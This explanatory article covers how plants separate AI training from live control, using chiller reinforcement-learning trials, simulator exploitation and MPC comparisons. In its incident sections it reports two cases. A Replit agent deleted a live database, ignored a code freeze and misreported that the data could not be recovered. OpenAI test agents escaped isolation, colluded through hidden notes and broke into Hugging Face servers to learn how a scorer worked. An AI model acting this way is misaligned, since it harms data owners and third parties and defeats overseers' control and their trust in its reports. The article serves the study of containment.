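# Keeping AI training apart from live industrial operation, and AI agents away from direct process control

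## How an industrial plant is controlled and where a learning agent fits

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment in power stations, waterworks, refineries, factories and large buildings. Most of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. Some operators now add learning agents, which choose actions using a model fitted to data, usually to save energy or to help staff diagnose faults.

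Operators who use a learning agent commonly take two precautions. They train and test the agent on simulators and recorded data, away from the running plant. In live operation, they let it advise people or adjust the targets of conventional controllers, but not move valves and motors itself. Either precaution can be taken without the other. An agent trained offline may control a valve directly, and one that still learns from the live plant may be limited to advising people.

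### A plant that cools a building

A water-cooled chiller plant is a convenient example because it is simple and learning agents have run real ones. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a plant works and what happened when DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane put an agent in charge of two of them, one at a university and one in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic.

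The plant moves heat out of the building in stages. Fans blow warm indoor air across coils filled with cold water, which cools and dries the air and warms the water. Pumps carry that water to the chiller, a refrigeration machine that extracts the heat and passes it to a second loop of water, the condenser loop. The condenser water flows to a cooling tower outside, where evaporation carries the heat into the atmosphere. Larger buildings have several chillers, towers and pumps, both for capacity and so that one can fail without the building overheating.

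### One control loop, from sensor to valve

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks a control loop into sensors, a controller and actuators. In a loop that cools the air leaving a coil to 13 °C, for example, the setpoint is the target value of 13 °C.

A sensor in the duct measures the air temperature. In many temperature sensors, electrical resistance changes with temperature, and a transmitter filters and scales that change into a standard signal, as IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains. The controller, a small industrial computer, receives a reading of 14.5 °C, subtracts the setpoint of 13 °C and uses the error of 1.5 degrees to calculate a new valve position. An actuator, here a motor on the valve stem, opens the chilled-water valve a little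 further. More cold water runs through the coil, the air cools, the next reading is lower, and the controller calculates again.

The usual calculation is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the error and $u$ the valve opening. The first term responds to the current error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants $K$ to suit the equipment. A conventional controller like this, which moves actuators to hold a setpoint, is called a regulatory controller. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID dominates this layer of industrial automation but is hard to tune where the process is complex or changes over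 time.

Control loops are also layered. The water in the coil has its own setpoint, perhaps 7 °C, and a separate loop inside the chiller holds it there. In most chiller plants, a list of hand-written rules called the sequence of operations determines that setpoint and when each machine turns on and off.

The best chilled-water setpoint depends on the cooling load. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated a cooling plant for an office in Brisbane. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) Warmer chilled water made the chiller about 3% more efficient per degree, but the coil then needed more water to provide the same cooling, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. The best setpoint fell from about 7.75 °C at light load to about 5.6 °C at heavy load. In this kind of supervisory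 control, software revises the setpoints every few minutes or hours, and the fast local loops track them. A learning agent fits here because the decisions are slow and a good fixed rule is hard to write.

How much a learning agent improves on rule-based control is unsettled. In three-month trials at two sites, Luo and colleagues measured energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with Trane's rules, which Trane had tuned beforehand. In simulations of plants without cold-water storage, Zhao and colleagues found that control could be at most 0.2% to 1.3% better than the best simple rule. Both results can be right, because the real agent had more equipment to coordinate and the simulated plants were deliberately small. Still, an owner with a well-chosen rule may lose rather little by keeping it.

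### The layers of the Purdue model

Engineers commonly sort industrial equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, a reference scheme that Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. Equipment at the bottom level interacts directly with the physical process, while systems at the top levels are used to run the business. In joint guidance published in December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, listed established and potential uses of AI at each level.

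| Level | In a cooled building | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature sensors, valves, pump motors | Their readings supply training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that positions the coil valve | A small pre-trained model on the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software for the chiller plant | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
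| 3: site supervision | The historian, a database of past readings from the whole site | A model predicts when machines will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, purchasing, accounts | Language models and AI agents improve business workflows |

Predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant.

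The levels also determine which machines may connect to each other. Stouffer and colleagues advise firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a Level 4 device cannot directly reach Levels 2, 1 or 0. Under that rule, an agent on the office network could not write a new setpoint directly to a chiller. It would have to go through Level 3, where other software or a person can inspect the request. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January 2026, so the guide's wording may change.

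Buildings do not always match the diagram. Luo and colleagues point out that cloud-connected building management systems are becoming more common, and that such a connection is one way to give an outside agent supervisory control. The model may then run on a computer far from the plant while its output still changes the water temperature.

### Why the safety instrumented system stands apart

A regulatory controller keeps a process near its target, but it is a poor final safeguard because a fault in the controller may itself push the process out of bounds. Plants with serious hazards therefore have a second set of equipment, the safety instrumented system, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit.

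An emergency shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as a shut-off valve. If the pressure sensor on a chemical reactor sticks at a low reading, the regulatory controller detects no fault and keeps feeding the reactor. A shutdown system that used the same sensor would miss the rising pressure too. With a separate sensor and valve, it closes the feed whatever the controller is doing. Stouffer and colleagues recount that engineers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection. Some newer designs exchange data with the ordinary controls, which gives operators more information but gives up some of that isolation.

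Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically have safety instrumented systems. An office chiller usually has simpler protection, such as cut-outs that stop the compressor when refrigerant pressure gets too high or the water nearly freezes. The chiller example is a limited guide to more dangerous plants, because a bad decision about a chiller mostly causes discomfort, expense or equipment damage, while one in a reactor can kill people.

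### Two kinds of learning agent

Reinforcement learning fits a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, by scoring the results of many actions. Its designers have to define a state, an action and a reward. For Luo and colleagues the state was 50 measurements, selected from 176 available ones. The action was a set of 12 values, among them a water temperature for each chiller between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), the flow of condenser water and the number of pumps to run. The reward was the energy the plant used in each five-minute step, with a minus sign. In general form the agent seeks the policy $\pi$ that gives the highest expected total:

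$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

A policy responds to what the process does, which even a good fixed schedule of commands cannot do. Bloor and colleagues give the example of a simplified process in which a high flow of coolant lowers the temperature nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A policy takes the resulting temperature as its next input, while a fixed schedule issues the same next command either way.

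The chiller plant's reward favours low energy use, so without limits the best choice would be to switch the plant off. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the measurements that would follow. At each step their software generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and later measurements for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The software dropped every combination that seemed likely to break a limit. It usually sent the plant the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of steps it instead tried a promising but uncertain combination to gather data. The software could guarantee the limits on actions, but it could keep the measurements within their limits only as far as the predictions were right.

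An agent built on a large language model works differently. The model takes in text and produces text. The software around it supplies the task and retrieved material, such as a page of the chiller manual and a day of sensor logs. The model can request a tool, such as a database query or a simulator run. The software executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it produces an answer or a command. What the agent can do to a plant therefore depends largely on its tools. It can use read access to the historian to explain why a chiller is drawing too much power, and it can change setpoints if it has a tool that writes them.

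*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in this field. In one study, an agent built on GPT-4o corrected a digital twin (a simulation of a particular plant, kept up to date with its data) for an inaccurate sensor, which cut the twin's temperature error from 1.04 °C to 0.30 °C. In another, a language-model framework for chiller control took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to choose which chillers should run but far too slow for control loops that repeat several times a second. Only four of the 66 studies reached a live pilot, and none reported sustained operation. The review covers peer-reviewed work indexed up to March 2026, so it would miss commercial products whose makers publish nothing.

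A PID controller is also more repeatable than a language model. With the same history, the controller gives the same output every time, while a language model can answer the same question differently because developers usually build some randomness into it.

### Training a model and running it

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Running the model, or inference, means computing an output from new data without changing the weights. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use.

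Zhao and colleagues finished training their agents before testing them. They trained them against simulators on a laptop for 9 to 25 minutes in each case, kept the version that did best in two validation periods, and tested it on weather from a separate period. Luo and colleagues continued training their model while it was in use. It chose settings every five minutes, and they retrained it every day on all the data collected so far, including the results of its own choices.

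They had little alternative, because they had no accurate simulator of either plant. The old records were not much help either, because the plant's fixed rules had produced nearly the same settings day after day. A model fitted to those records tended to ignore the settings and predict energy use from weather and load alone. Data from the agent's own varied choices corrected this and also captured quirks that no manual lists. In one case a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common supply pipe, and the agent learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F in the pipe. If a technician recalibrated the sensor, the learned correction would be wrong until the model was retrained on new data, and it would stay wrong in a frozen model.

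A language-model agent's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen, because it takes in manuals, logs, stored memory and tool results while it runs. An edit to a maintenance document, for example, can change the advice it gives the next day.

The chiller agent of Luo and colleagues learned from the live plant every day, but it was largely kept away from direct process control. Its output went to the building management system, which checked each action, could alter it, and left the equipment's own controllers to hold the setpoints. A human operator had to flip a switch before the system accepted anything from the agent, and could flip it back. Luo and colleagues call the agent's output "recommendations", but once the switch was on nobody approved them one by one, so the agent's role was supervisory rather than advisory. An engineer could also do the reverse by training a policy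 in a simulator, freezing it, and wiring its output to the coil valve in place of the PID controller.

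## What it means to keep training apart from live operation

Freezing the weights is only part of what plant owners mean when they keep training apart from live operation. The practice consists of three separations:

1. The model's weights do not change while it is in use.
2. Data leaves the plant without opening a way back in.
3. The training environment holds no credentials, such as passwords or access keys, for live equipment.

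An engineer can easily check that frozen weights have not changed, because the weights are stored in a file. The engineer computes a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compares it with the checksum of the approved version.

Making data flow only one way takes more work. The common method is push-based transfer, in which a computer inside the plant opens the connection and sends out a copy of the historian's readings, while the firewall refuses every connection that starts outside. Ordinary network connections still carry replies, so a compromised machine at the receiving end could send back something harmful. A data diode blocks replies in hardware, with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back.

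Credentials determine what the training computers could do if they reached the plant anyway.

Each separation can hold while the other two fail. The owner of a chiller plant might buy a frozen model from a vendor whose engineers log in to the building management system whenever they want data. The weights are fixed, but the connection runs both ways and the vendor has a working password. A second owner might export readings through a diode while the agent keeps learning on a computer in the basement and an old password from the installation remains on the training server. Nobody could use that password through the diode, but a thief could use it from a laptop plugged in on site. A third owner might give the training side no credentials, but leave the historian open to outside queries and install new weights every night.

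With one-way data, someone also has to bring the trained model back into the plant, on a disk or through a separate transfer that staff inspect. A technician can do that once a month, but doing it every night is a burden. For an agent that updates its weights every five minutes, it is unworkable unless the training computer is inside the plant. Frequent retraining therefore makes it harder to keep the plant closed.

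### How often the weights change

A continuously learning model, the opposite of a frozen one, adjusts its weights after every action or every few actions. Many models fall between these extremes, with owners who retrain them periodically and leave the weights unchanged in between. Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller agent daily, so it made up to 288 decisions with each set of weights.

The interval leaves time for a check. Luo and colleagues built one after they found that ordinary accuracy scores missed the fault that mattered most, a model that ignored the settings it was supposed to choose. They wrote down a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce. When the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), for example, two chillers used more energy than one, but at 800 tons two used less. Their test took a real record, changed one setting,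 left everything else alone, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{\left|\hat{\Delta}_{d,r} - \Delta_{d,r}\right|}{n_r}$$

Here $R$ is the set of relationships, $D$ is the set of records, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change, $\Delta$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ is a scale factor that makes the relationships comparable. A lower score is better. This score became their main criterion for deploying a new model, and they sometimes accepted a larger ordinary prediction error to improve it.

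An owner could run such a test every night before putting new weights into operation. With continuous learning, the weights will have changed a few minutes after the model passes the test, so the owner has to rely mostly on limits outside the model.

### The exploration problem

A fault-detection model can learn from records alone. A reinforcement-learning agent has a harder task because it gets feedback only on the actions it takes. If the old controller always held the condenser water at 75 °F, no record shows how much energy the plant would have used at 70 °F, so somebody or something has to try it. Researchers call this exploration, and it is the main reason operators are wary of letting an agent learn on a running plant.

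In the simplest scheme, the agent takes the action it rates best most of the time and tries something else in a small random share of steps. An agent that decides every five minutes makes

$$\frac{24 \times 60}{5} = 288$$

decisions a day. If it explores in 1% of them, it takes about three experimental actions daily, and only about one day in 18 passes without any. Luo and colleagues set the share at 5%, or about 14 experimental actions for each day that the agent was in control.

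Whether three random actions a day are acceptable depends on the plant. Five minutes of slightly wrong water temperature in an office building wastes a little electricity. In a chemical reactor, five minutes may be enough to cause a change that the next action cannot undo. Plant engineers also experiment. To tune a PID loop, they often move the valve by a fixed step and record the response, but they choose a quiet hour, warn the operators and watch what happens. An agent that explores at random is as likely to experiment on the hottest afternoon of the year, when every chiller is near capacity.

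Three actions a day give an agent very little to learn from. Luo and colleagues counted on the order of 10 million possible combinations of settings at their plant, even on a coarse grid and before applying any limits. At 14 trials a day, trying each combination once would take about 1,900 years. The agent therefore has to generalize from a tiny sample, and its generalizations will be worst at the beginning. A simulator can run through years of operation in minutes without risking equipment, although what the agent learns there is only as good as the simulator.

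Bad sensor data can also harm an agent that trains during live operation. Luo and colleagues repaired or dropped historical data with missing readings, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value or unexpected units. Similar faults occurred while the agent was running. Automatic checks caught many of them, but the team found others only when they examined the agent's performance or noticed that the plant had stopped accepting its commands. An agent that retrains every night may learn from a stuck sensor's readings before anyone notices the fault. A frozen model can still act on those readings, but they don't change its weights, so it will recover when a technician replaces the sensor.

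### The chiller trials of 2021

Luo and colleagues accepted these risks at two working chiller plants, using an algorithm similar to one that already controlled cooling in Google's data centers. The results from one site cover July to November 2021.

The agent and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather and with similar weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after every handover, because the water temperatures then still reflected the previous controller's settings. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The savings of about 9% and 13% come from that comparison. They were largest in cool weather and at light load, when the equipment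 had spare capacity and there were more ways to run it.

The exploration was deliberate, and its design is instructive. Call the average energy prediction of the agent's ten neural networks $\mu_E$ and their disagreement $\sigma_E$. In an ordinary step the agent chose the action with the highest value of

$$-\mu_E - \alpha\,\sigma_E$$

and in an experimental step it drew an action at random, favoring those with a high value of

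$$-\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1. For the plant's limits, disagreement always counted against an action. To pass, a candidate needed

$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the average and disagreement for a measurement such as water temperature, and $u$ is its upper limit. This applied in experimental steps as well, so the agent could gamble on energy but had to leave a wider margin wherever it was unsure about a limit. The weakness is that ten networks fitted to the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Their disagreement is then small, and the margin shrinks when the plant most needs it.

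Luo and colleagues also kept the decisions with the longest-lasting effects away from the learned model. A chiller could start or stop only once every two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so hand-written rules determined how many chillers ran. The agent's other decisions, such as changing the water flow, had effects that mostly disappeared within minutes. If the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, the old controller took over automatically.

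If 5% of actions were experimental, about 45 days of control at each site would have included some 650 of them. The agent stayed within its limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some violations occurred because the team had set limits too tight for either controller to meet.

The trials show that an agent can learn on a live plant without obvious harm, if the plant tolerates mistakes fairly well and engineers from two large companies watch the agent closely. They are weaker evidence that learning on the plant produced the savings. The agent improved over the months, but Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: more data, repairs to the software during the trial, and autumn weather that made larger savings possible. They had no time to run a second version for comparison.

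The evidence is better that the agent needed varied data, whatever the source. The old controller had produced about ten times as many records as the agent, but Luo and colleagues eventually discarded them all. With those records included, the model could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although the pumps drew a lot of power.

By the definition above, these trials hardly separated training from live operation. The weights changed every day, and software outside the building management system received readings and sent settings back. Protection came from the checks on those settings and the old controller.

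### Whether a frozen model with a memory is still learning

The definition becomes harder to apply when the weights stay fixed but the agent keeps notes. Many language-model agents store text from one task and read it in the next. Their behavior can be written as

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, m)$$

where $a$ is the action, $\theta$ the weights, $s$ the current situation and $m$ the stored text, including the standing instructions that developers call the prompt. Freezing $\theta$ does nothing to $m$.

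Luo and colleagues' agent learned through retraining to correct for the chiller sensor that read 2 °F too high. A language-model agent could produce the same water temperature by saving the note "Chiller 2 reads high, so add 2 °F to its setpoint." If a technician later recalibrated the sensor, both agents would make the same error. It would be strange to call only one of them a learning system.

Almost every controller has some memory. The integral term in a PID controller depends on past errors, though nobody worries that the controller is learning during operation. This memory is a single number, and an engineer can work out in advance what the controller will do for every value it might take. Nobody can do this for a page of notes stored by an agent. A useful test for learning is whether what the agent has stored can change its behavior in ways that its owner did not check before putting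 it into service. An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory is still learning by this test, and its owner has kept only a small part of the benefit of freezing the weights.

One advantage of notes over weights is that people can read them. An engineer who finds the line about chiller 2 can delete it, but the same information would be hard to find in a neural network's weights. An owner who wants the agent to stay as tested can wipe its memory after each task, or keep the memory and prompt fixed, like the weights, and change them only after a review. Both options make the agent less useful. A maintenance assistant that forgets every repair is a poor one, and many owners will reasonably accept a growing memory in an agent that only gives advice.

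### Replit's agent and the live database

Software companies have long kept their development environment, where programmers build and test, separate from the live systems that customers use. The development environment is the counterpart of a training environment, and AI agents have already crossed the boundary between development and live systems.

Replit's service lets people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a 12-day experiment with the service. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data and wrote that this "should never be possible."

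Replit acknowledged in its announcement *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* that apps on its service had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. The agent could delete live records because the credentials it used for ordinary work also gave it permission to do so. Freezing the model's weights would not have removed that permission.

According to SaaStr, the agent also kept changing code during a declared freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin had assumed that the preview and development databases were separate from the live one. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered it manually, which a plant could not do with a wrecked compressor. The damage was also limited because the app was a demonstration, though it contained real data. heise online's *Artificial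 intelligence* reports that he lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit changed the design within days. By 24 July it was beta testing separate development and live databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The current arrangement described in Replit's documentation is close to what a careful plant owner would want. The agent cannot modify the live database that Replit manages. For most apps it can read live data, but only from a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. When the agent alters the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column, the change reaches the live database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers to test them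 on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval.

However, some old connections remained after the redesign. Under an earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so two apps could write to the same data. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. Replit's separation also does not cover connections that users add to outside databases. An old plant is likely to have similar leftovers, such as a vendor account that nobody closed.

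### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment that did have a boundary. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got onto the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its live servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

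The evaluation group METR sent investigators to OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

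The separation of network connections failed first. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared internal services, some of which had their own connections. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access had "proved insufficient." The separation of credentials was also weak. Many test jobs had shared a single credential for an internal service, and once the agents were on the internet, they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Agents can therefore obtain credentials for someone's live systems even if the company running the tests gives its test environment none. An industrial company would be similarly exposed if its training computers and plant network shared a software repository or login service.

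Moving training away from the plant protects the plant's equipment from experimental actions, but the agent still experiments on the training environment. The chiller agent could try only combinations of 12 settings, whereas a language-model agent with a command line can act on anything its computer can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the behavior in the incident to training runs in May and June. Over one of these runs, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission. Training rewarded some of this cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the July tests.

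The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Developers often have good reasons to test a model without such safeguards, but the isolation of the test environment then has to be sufficient by itself.

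The agents' messages are also some of the best evidence on memory. These agents accumulated know-how for days, even though an evaluation does not normally update a model's weights. OpenAI found that the unauthorized communication often began when one agent left a note for itself as "a form of external memory" and others discovered it. METR describes an agent that arrived about ten hours after the main message board began and received a file of another agent's findings on how to cheat. The notes also changed how agents behaved. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside the test, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

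OpenAI had early warnings. In late May an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to a test run that was misusing the shared service, but they decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service, removed the shared credential from new jobs and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

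OpenAI then shut down the evaluation and locked away the research model's weights. It has since been restricting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations, with two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work, so that a single fault should not let an agent out. Such work must now run inside isolated virtual machines. Software monitors the written reasoning of the more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for a time, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. METR did not examine these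 remedies, so the only evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

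## What an agent trained off the plant can get wrong

An agent that never experiments on the running plant has to learn from a substitute. Engineers use four substitutes, often in combination, and each leaves out something different.

| Substitute | What the agent learns from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Equations for heat, flow and chemical reactions | Wear, faults, delays and the habits of the people on site |
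| Digital twin | Similar equations, fitted to one plant's readings | Anything without a sensor, and changes since the last fit |
| Recorded operating data | What happened under the old controller | The results of actions that nobody took |
| Imitation | The old controller's choices | The reasons for those choices, and any better ones |

A physics simulator can estimate what happens in situations that no record covers. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, chose one for a chemical plant because estimates based only on records can be very poor outside the recorded range. The drawback is that each new building needs its own digital twin, and policies trained for one building rarely work in another, according to *Building2Building* (2026).

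Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, suggest a less demanding approach, which is to start with a copy of the existing controller, improve it on a model of the process, and only then let it learn on the plant. They expected this to prevent safety violations there, but a copied controller can still behave badly. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, started a heating agent by imitation in an occupied house in Indiana. After imitation, the agent gave almost no weight to indoor temperature, so it let the house get cold, and the occupants complained on the second day.

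They also found that imitating a controller conflicts with learning how the house heats and cools, because the agent needs records of the controller's ordinary behavior for the first and records in which someone varied the heating more than usual for the second.

### How training finds a simulator's errors

Small errors throughout a simulator don't cancel out in training, because training selects the policies with the highest simulated scores, and some of those scores are high only because of an error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the typical result as a policy that is brilliant in simulation but fails catastrophically in the real world.

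Suppose a chiller plant really draws 300 kW under every permitted combination of settings, and the simulator's prediction for each combination has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2%, or 6 kW. The best-looking of 100 combinations will then appear to save about 15 kW, or 5%, although it saves nothing. With 100,000 combinations, the most that Luo and colleagues' software compared in one step, the false saving grows to about 26 kW, or 9%. In practice similar settings have similar errors, which makes the false saving smaller. But a policy makes many choices in sequence, so it can move the simulated plant into conditions where the errors are largest and keep it there.

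Omissions from a simulator can do more damage than small random errors. Colder condenser water generally makes a chiller more efficient, so a simple simulator rewards an agent for running the cooling-tower fans hard on a cold night. But many real chillers need a minimum pressure difference to keep refrigerant and oil moving, and may shut down if the condenser water gets too cold. An agent trained in a simulator without that limit will make the water as cold as it can.

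*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats exploitation as a reversal of rank. Let $J$ be a policy's real score and $\hat{J}$ its simulated score. Training exploits the simulator when it prefers policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ and

$$\hat{J}(\pi_1) > \hat{J}(\pi_2) \quad\text{although}\quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2)$$

An inaccurate simulator can be harmless. If it overstates every machine's power use by 10%, it still ranks policies correctly by energy use. But a simulator that understates only the pumps' power use will favor policies that pump too much water.

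One common defense is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that a policy cannot depend on any single value. Kubosawa and colleagues give air temperature and raw material composition as examples of such parameters. A second defense is to make the agent cautious where the model has little data. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Where uncertainty was high, the method kept the process further from its limits and reduced the agent's reward. Neither defense deals reliably with the cold-night shutdown if the effect is missing from every version of the simulator and from the data.

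### What past records cannot show

Records contain no simulator errors, but they contain little information about settings that the old controller never chose, as the chiller trials showed. A model trained on records can also misjudge the actions that do appear in them. Suppose operators start a second chiller only on hot afternoons. The records then show higher energy use when two chillers run than when one does. A model may learn that the second chiller causes the increase, when the heat is the reason both for running it and for the higher energy use. To separate the effect of the chiller from that of the heat, the model needs records of some hot afternoons with one chiller or some mild ones with two, and a plant run by a fixed rule may have neither.

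Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on records. Many of its methods keep the policy close to actions that occur often in the data, which limits both how far it can go wrong and how much it can improve. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran such an agent for 2,000 hours in a working data center. They measured savings of 14% to 21% in cooling energy and no violations of safety or operating limits. How well the method works elsewhere depends on how varied the records are. Meta filled the gaps in its own records by adding simulated conditions that its data centers had not yet experienced, as *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains.

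### The case for model predictive control

Mowbray and colleagues raise an obvious objection that process engineers have to this training. If a model of the plant is available, why not use model predictive control (MPC) instead?

MPC uses the model during operation. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next $N$ steps:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\ell(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

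Here $s_t$ is the state of the plant, $a_t$ the action, $\ell$ the cost of one step and $f$ the model. Limits on temperatures or equipment are added as constraints. The controller sends only the first action to the plant, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. In a chiller plant, it might plan four hours of chilled-water setpoints from a forecast of the cooling load, send the first, and make a new plan 15 minutes later.

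The objection is strong. With an accurate model, MPC gives good control without training, and engineers can read the limits in the optimization problem they wrote. With an inaccurate model, a trained agent learns the model's errors. MPC also relies on an imperfect model, but it corrects its plan at every step and plans only a short way ahead, so errors have less chance to build up.

Defenders of reinforcement learning have two main replies. First, Mowbray and colleagues point out that no model matches the real process, and that versions of MPC designed for uncertainty usually need that uncertainty described in a convenient mathematical form. A learning agent needs only a simulator it can run many times. Second, MPC must solve its problem before the next action is due, so engineers often shorten the horizon or simplify the model, while a trained policy did its heavy computing beforehand. Bloor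 and colleagues add that on-or-off choices, such as which machines to run, can make the MPC problem slow to solve. Kubosawa and colleagues favor reinforcement learning for strongly nonlinear operations, such as changing a chemical plant from one product to another, but warn that nobody can be sure in advance that training will succeed.

Direct comparisons mostly support the objection when the model is good. In the studies collected by *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most researchers who had a known model found that MPC did better than reinforcement learning, with costs lower by less than 4% in two cases and by 16% in another. Some reported that reinforcement learning did better where the model was poor, but they had not tried versions of MPC designed for poor models.

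In a rare field comparison, Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC and a learning agent for a month each in the house in Indiana, and both adjusted the thermostat's setpoint. Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and the learning agent 20.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The learning agent kept the house cooler, at 18.3 °C on average against 19.1 °C. Adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings were 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for the agent, again too close to show which saved more. The agent's clearest advantage was labor. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the control work for another house would take about two days, compared with five for MPC.

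The two methods also overlap. The agent in that house planned ahead with a model, as MPC does, but learned both the model and the costs from data. Luo and colleagues' chiller agent was also close to MPC, since it used a learned model and a short horizon.

An owner can test whether learning is likely to help before paying for it. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, simulate an ordinary MPC controller and an imaginary one that has perfect knowledge of every coming disturbance. They then calculate

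$$\kappa = \text{average of}\left(1-\frac{c_{\text{perfect}}}{c_{\text{ordinary}}}\right)$$

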